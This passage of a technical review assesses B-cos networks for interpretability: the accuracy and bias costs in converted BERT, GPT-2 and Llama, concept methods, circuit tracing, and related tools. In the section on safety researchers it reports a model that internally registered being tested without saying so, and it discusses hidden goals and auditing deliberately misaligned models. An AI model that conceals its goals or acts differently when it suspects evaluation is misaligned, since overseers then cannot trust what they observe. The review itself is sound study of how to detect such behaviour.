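The table leaves out input times gradient, which also needs only one backward pass and should take about the same amount of computation. B-cos explanations therefore save computation only in comparison with the more elaborate methods.

### Accuracy and bias in BERT

Wang and colleagues convert a language model and train it for its task at the same time. They report that B-cos BERT lost about one percentage point of accuracy on news topics and hate speech. On IMDB, a film review dataset, accuracy fell from 94.06% to 91.00%. The loss on hate speech may be larger than reported, since another table in the same paper lists 80.77% for the conventional model and 78.64% for the B-cos one, a difference of 2.13 points.

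More training recovers part of the lost accuracy. Converting BERT first, training it on general text for 20 passes and only then teaching it the film-review task raised accuracy to 92.87%, but took more than eight times as many training steps as the combined method.

Conversion to a B-cos network can also amplify a model's biases. In the HateXplain hate-speech dataset, 49.02% of the test posts containing the word "black" are labelled toxic. The conventional model classified 52.94% of these posts as toxic, while the B-cos models classified 59.80% as toxic at B = 1, 56.86% at B = 1.5 and 73.53% at B = 2.5.

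Wang and colleagues conclude that B-cosification increases reliance on such words, particularly when B is large. The increase at B = 2.5 is hard to dismiss, although that model's general tendency to predict "toxic" may account for part of it. The smaller differences are not reliable. The percentages are consistent with a sample of 102 posts, and if that was the sample size, the conventional model and the B = 1.5 model differ by only four posts. The rate also does not rise steadily with B, since it was higher at B = 1 than at B = 1.5.

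The explanations can help people find such errors, as in the example of the post about racism. This advantage has to be weighed against the chance that the conversion made the error more likely. Wang and colleagues leave the use of B-cos models for detecting and reducing bias to future work.

### Models that generate text

The later version of the paper adds GPT-2 small and Llama-3.2-1B, which generate text one token at a time. Wang and colleagues used B = 1.1 for both, a much weaker setting than in the image networks. When the cosine between a unit's weights and its input is 0.1, B = 2 cuts the unit's output by 90%, while B = 1.1 cuts it by 21%. They also kept the output layer linear because it shares its weights with the layer that turns tokens into vectors. The contributions can still add up exactly, but there is no alignment pressure on that layer.

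After the conversion, the researchers trained GPT-2 on another 500,000 sentences of web text and Llama on 4 million. They tested the models on BLiMP, which is a set of grammar examples, and on a task called indirect object identification (IOI). In an IOI example such as "Anna and Tom went to the shop, and Tom gave a bag to", the model should continue with "Anna". An explanation gets 1 point if it ranks the word that supports the right answer first, 1/2 if it ranks it second, 1/3 if third and so on. The explanation score is the average over all examples.

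| | GPT-2 small | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|
| "Perplexity", original model | 3.10 | 2.51 |
| "Perplexity", B-cos model | 3.04 | 2.64 |
| BLiMP explanations, B-cos | 0.7561 | 0.6969 |
| BLiMP explanations, best other method | 0.7391 | 0.6201 |
| IOI explanations, B-cos | 1.0 | 0.9913 |
| IOI explanations, best other method | 1.0 | 0.4767 |

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next token, and lower is better. A perplexity of 3.10 would mean that GPT-2 small had, on average, narrowed the next token to the equivalent of about three equally likely options, which is far too low for such a small model. The figures are probably natural logarithms of perplexity, in which case GPT-2's perplexity fell from about 22 to 21 and Llama's rose from about 12.3 to 14.0, an increase of 14%.

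The comparison may also favour the B-cos models, because the baselines are the original models and Wang and colleagues don't describe giving them the same extra training. GPT-2's small improvement could come entirely from the additional web text. Llama's performance fell despite the extra training.

B-cos explanations only tied with those of two older methods on the IOI test for GPT-2, and their lead on BLiMP was small. The large lead for Llama is weaker evidence, because the table has no Llama results for those two methods. The scores, like the pathologists' rankings, also measure agreement with what ought to matter, whether or not the model used it.

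### From one billion parameters to current models

Llama-3.2-1B has about one billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and leading language models have hundreds of times as many or more. Results from vision transformers give some reason to expect conversion to work at that size, since the accuracy loss shrank as the networks grew, both in training from scratch and with ALOE. But those were image models with B = 2. The two language models are too few to establish a trend, and they used so little alignment pressure that it is unclear whether their results would carry over to a stronger setting.

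Even a perfectly converted large model would produce a great many explanations. Each generated token has its own map over everything that came before it. With a prompt of n tokens and an answer of m tokens, the number of contributions is

mn + m(m − 1)/2

A prompt of 10,000 tokens and an answer of 1,000 would give about 10.5 million contribution scores, one for each pair of an answer token and a token before it. Software could add the scores up by paragraph or show only the largest, but someone would then have to decide what to leave out.

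Many of the contributions would also come from words the model had written itself. To trace an answer back to the prompt, a reader would have to explain those words too. The exact sum doesn't extend back through them, because the model picks each token from a list of probabilities and the linear summary leaves out this choice.

Maser and colleagues tried a small version of the problem by attaching their copy of SigLIP2 to Gemma-9B, an unconverted language model with about nine billion parameters, so that the combined system could describe photographs. To explain a word in a description, they used AttnLRP to trace it back through Gemma, then used the B-cos contributions to trace it to the pixels. Some of the resulting maps matched the words well, such as the map for "racket", which highlighted the tennis racket. Others didn't, including maps for a photograph of a man with an elephant. Maser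 and colleagues suggest that the model may have relied on misleading associations or on words it had already written, or that AttnLRP may have given a wrong explanation. They could not tell which, because part of each explanation came from a post-hoc method.

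## B-cos networks and mechanistic interpretability

The map for "racket" connected a word to a patch of pixels but did not show the steps in between. Mechanistic interpretability researchers study those steps by trying to identify the internal features and computations that produce a network's outputs. Many do so because they worry about AI systems whose outputs look fine but are produced for bad reasons.

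### What safety researchers want to know

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, wants researchers to understand the inner workings of AI systems "before models reach an overwhelming level of power". In practice, this means finding out whether a model has a hidden goal, deceives its users, or behaves well only when it suspects a test. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues translated the model's internal activity into text, as described in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026). In some cases the text indicated that the model thought it was being tested, although its answers never mentioned this.

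A list of input contributions would probably not show why a model refuses to help plan a burglary. It may refuse because burglary is harmful, or because the odd wording of the request suggests a test. The list could attribute the refusal mostly to the same words either way, since the difference lies in what the model computed from them. A hidden goal is even harder to find this way. Training stores it in the weights, so it is present for every prompt and corresponds to no particular token. The linear summary includes the effect of the weights but always attributes it to tokens.

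Contributions are more useful when the concern is about a particular input, such as the post about racism that a B-cos BERT labelled toxic largely because of one word.

### Features, circuits and sparse autoencoders

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) defines features as the interpretable building blocks of a model's computations, and circuits as the processes by which features interact to produce outputs. In an image classifier, one feature might respond to wheels and another to yellow paint, and a circuit might combine them to produce the label "school bus".

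Individual units are the obvious candidates for features, but many seem to respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition: a network that needs more concepts than it has units spreads each concept over many units. A sparse autoencoder is a small extra network that tries to undo this. It rewrites a layer's output a as a combination of a few entries from a large dictionary:

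u = ReLU(Wa + b),  a ≈ uV

Each number in u gives the strength of one entry, and the corresponding row of V gives the pattern of activity that the entry represents. Training keeps most of the numbers in u at zero. Researchers then try to name an entry by looking at the inputs that activate it most strongly.

### Splitting a B-cos network in the middle

B-cos networks suit this kind of work because the linear summary can start or stop at any layer. Cut a network after some layer with output a. The layers before the cut collapse into one matrix and the layers after it into another:

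a = P(x) x,  y = Q(a) a

P divides each unit's activation among the pixels, and Q divides each logit among the units.

In their 2023 paper, Böhle and colleagues used the first half of this calculation to visualize what units inside a network respond to, and found some that respond to bicycle wheels or birds' beaks. These examples don't show how many other units are equally clear.

In *FaCT*, Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues (2025) put sparse autoencoders inside B-cos networks. They work at Böhle's former institute, and Schiele is a co-author. They froze B-cos classifiers already trained on ImageNet and inserted an autoencoder with a dictionary of 8,192 or 16,384 concepts, of which at most 8, 16 or 32 could be active at each position in the image. The autoencoder's encoder has no bias terms, so the pixels' contributions still add up exactly to each concept's activation, and the concepts'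 contributions add up exactly to the logit. For one picture of a school bus, an early-layer concept for the colour yellow supplied 4.3% of the "school bus" logit.

The ≈ sign in the autoencoder's formula means that the reconstruction is only approximate. Usually the model goes on using its original activity, so whatever the dictionary fails to capture remains unexplained. In FaCT, the later layers receive only the reconstruction, so they use nothing outside the dictionary, but the reconstruction error lowers accuracy. FaCT reports a loss of less than 3% on ImageNet for every network tested, compared with the original B-cos network.

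### Are the concepts any good?

Parchami-Araghi and colleagues first checked whether each concept highlights the same kind of thing in different images. They used DINOv2, a separate image model, to describe the highlighted regions numerically. A concept's score was the similarity between these descriptions, minus the score for random highlights. FaCT's concepts scored 0.37, against 0.09 for the B-cos network's own units.

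They also asked 38 volunteers to rate, from 1 to 5, how interpretable a concept was from the ten images that activated it most. The volunteers rated FaCT's concepts far more interpretable than the B-cos units. So alignment pressure does not seem to make individual units easy to interpret, even if it helps with the maps of whole logits.

That result seems to conflict with a recent argument by Cammarata in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, thinks that researchers misread the early evidence for superposition and can study most neurons directly. In the last layer of InceptionV1, an image classifier that early circuit research relied on, almost no neurons were easy to interpret. After ordinary improvements to the architecture, with the same size and training data, 99–100% were. Cammarata calls this view a working hypothesis. If it is right,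 sparse autoencoders are less necessary than most researchers have assumed, and a network's design can greatly affect how easy it is to interpret, even when nobody chose the design for that purpose. Researchers would then have reason to ask why the B-cos units did so badly.

The volunteers' ratings of early-layer concepts rose by about half a point on average when they also saw the pixel contributions. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the published comparison covers concepts that averaged 2.5 or less without the contributions, and concepts chosen for a low score tend to score higher the next time anyway. The 38 volunteers were also split into ten groups, so each group had only about four raters.

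The deletion test is more convincing because it changes what happens inside the network. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues removed concepts in order of contribution, largest first. The logit and the accuracy fell faster than when they ordered the concepts by older importance measures. In one middle layer, accuracy collapsed after they deleted only a few concepts that contributed to every decision. The researchers regard this as a sign of faithfulness, and their ordering still outperformed the older measures when they protected those concepts from deletion. But concepts that are active for every image resemble the image edges that one of Böhle's networks used in place of bias terms, in that they strongly affect the output but do little to explain why the network classified a particular image as a bus.

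One example shows what concepts add to a heatmap. A network misclassified a photograph of basketball as volleyball, and the ordinary B-cos maps did not make clear why. FaCT found four concepts that contributed to both the basketball and volleyball logits, which the researchers describe as a ball, jerseys, a person with a shirt, and limbs. An automatic labelling tool gave matching labels for the ball and the jerseys, but its best of three suggestions for the other two were "rugby" and "flexible". The concepts' names are therefore open to interpretation, even though their contributions to the logits are exact.

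### Circuit tracing

Ameisen and colleagues, at Anthropic, trace circuits in language models that nobody designed to be interpretable. They train a relative of the sparse autoencoder, called a cross-layer transcoder, to imitate the model's feed-forward blocks, the parts of a transformer that process each token separately. For Claude 3.5 Haiku they used up to 30 million features. They then hold the attention patterns and the divisors in the normalisation layers at the values these had for one prompt. With those fixed, the direct effect of feature s on a later feature t is

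A = a_s · w

where a_s is the activation of s and w is a weight that applies to this prompt only. The effects on t add up exactly to its input, before its activation threshold. This is the same arithmetic as W(x)x.

The result is a graph with intermediate steps, which a B-cos map from tokens to output lacks. For example, when the model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG", a contribution map could credit the three relevant words. The graph also shows features for saying the first letter of each word, which feed into a feature for saying "DAG". Researchers can test such a graph by switching off a feature in the original model. Across pairs of features, the graph's predicted influence had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect.

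Holding attention fixed has the same drawback here as in B-cos transformers. If a text mentions Aunt Sally and later breaks off after the word "Aunt", the graph traces the prediction "Sally" to the earlier "Sally". It omits the interesting fact that the model attended to that word because "Aunt" came before it. Ameisen and colleagues write that in many cases this omission makes their graphs "essentially useless".

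Some other problems with transcoders don't arise for B-cos networks. On a test that excluded easy predictions, the largest transcoder for an 18-layer model led to the same next token as the original only half the time. The researchers therefore add error terms that make the outputs match for the prompt they are studying, but nobody can interpret those terms. For one scrambled request to write malware, error terms accounted for nearly everything on the prompt's tokens. Even with matching outputs, the substitute model may work differently inside, and when the researchers disturbed both models in the same way, the discrepancies grew from layer to layer. FaCT avoids this because it explains the same network that gives the answer.

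FaCT shares another limit with attribution graphs, though, when an output depends on a feature being inactive. In Claude, for example, features for familiar names suppress "can't answer" features, and understanding a made-up answer requires knowing why the "can't answer" features were off. The graphs leave out inactive features by default. In FaCT, any concept outside the 8, 16 or 32 most active contributes exactly zero, regardless of why it was excluded.

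### Exact sums for ordinary language models

A more direct challenge to B-cos networks comes from Golden, in *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models*. Many open-weight models, including Llama 3 and Qwen 3, already lack bias terms in their linear layers. Golden observed that every operation in them has the form A(x)x, froze each A(x) at its value for a given text, and computed one matrix per input token:

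y = J₁x₁ + J₂x₂ + … + J_k x_k

Here each x is a token's vector and y is the model's final internal vector, from which it predicts the next token. The sum reproduced y with a relative error below 10⁻¹³ for models of up to 14 billion parameters. An earlier version, *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, tested models of up to 70 billion parameters at lower numerical precision. The method required no retraining and did not reduce the models' accuracy. The full calculation took about 10 seconds for eight tokens on a model with 3 billion parameters. Because this is slow for long texts, Golden offers an approximation that needs less computation.

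Exactness is therefore no reason to convert a language model to B-cos. Like B-cos contributions, Golden's matrices depend on a convention. Llama's feed-forward blocks multiply two quantities computed from their input. Golden holds the first fixed and credits the input only through the second. Crediting it only through the first would give an equally exact sum.

A B-cos conversion can still offer a matrix that people find easier to read. Golden's matrices are partly readable. For the text "The bridge out of Marin is the", the strongest directions in Qwen's later layers correspond to words such as "bridge", "highway" and "exit", but some of the weaker ones correspond to "Saddam" and "Kuwait". A fair test would use the same grammar examples to score the contributions that Golden's method computes from an unconverted Llama and the B-cos contributions from the converted one.

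Both kinds of matrix apply to one input at a time, and Golden notes that the matrix would be extremely different for a nearby input. Anthropic's Jacobian lens avoids this limit by giving up exactness. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) explain in *Circuits Updates* that the lens averages a model's gradients over many token positions to get one matrix per layer, which researchers use to read out the concepts the model represents there. Their improved version first groups similar activations and discards groups that give poor results. It brought out the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably.

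### Other models built to be understood

B-cos networks are also no longer the only attempt to make language models interpretable by design. OpenAI has trained weight-sparse transformers, in which most weights are zero. Each unit connects to only a few others, which leaves fewer connections to trace in a circuit. The B-cos transform doesn't reduce the number of connections. The start-up Guide Labs has an 8-billion-parameter language model, about eight times the size of the B-cos Llama, that it describes as interpretable.

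Comparing such different designs is difficult because most tests score explanation methods rather than models. Colin, Oliver and Serre (2026) argue in *From Interpretability Methods to Interpretable Models* that computer vision researchers have put almost all their effort into methods and have seldom asked how interpretable the models are, or whether newer ones are more interpretable. B-cos research has a few results of the kind they ask for. For example, Maser and colleagues found that post-hoc methods also improved on a B-cos copy of DINOv3, which suggests that the model itself had become more interpretable.

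### Anthropic's change of priorities

In *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026), Lindsey announced that Anthropic's interpretability team had moved away from its long-standing aim of fully understanding the mechanisms of neural networks. The team now focuses more on work it expects to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Part of the reason is that models increasingly solve problems without writing out their reasoning, so people who read only the text may miss more. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at solving problems this way than earlier Claude models. A year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Google DeepMind's team had reported a similar shift from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems it could solve directly.

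This is a setback for the hope that circuit research would soon yield a full description of a large model. It doesn't show that such a description is impossible, and Anthropic continues with basic research. B-cos contributions were never a full description of the mechanism, so they don't depend on that hope. But the safety teams want to inspect the models that companies deploy, and a B-cos conversion produces a different model. The language models converted so far have at most about a billion parameters.

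The tools that these teams now favour are also far from exact. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues train one language model to describe an internal state in words and another to rebuild the state from the description. Nothing in the training directly rewards faithful descriptions, so they check their findings with other methods. An exact decomposition might serve as one such check. One of their tests would also suit B-cos networks well. In it, automated investigators try to work out what is wrong with a model that researchers have deliberately misaligned, and those that could read the text descriptions did better than those using baseline tools. Repeating the test on a B-cos model with a planted fault, with B-cos contributions in place of the descriptions, would show whether an exact decomposition helps investigators find the fault.
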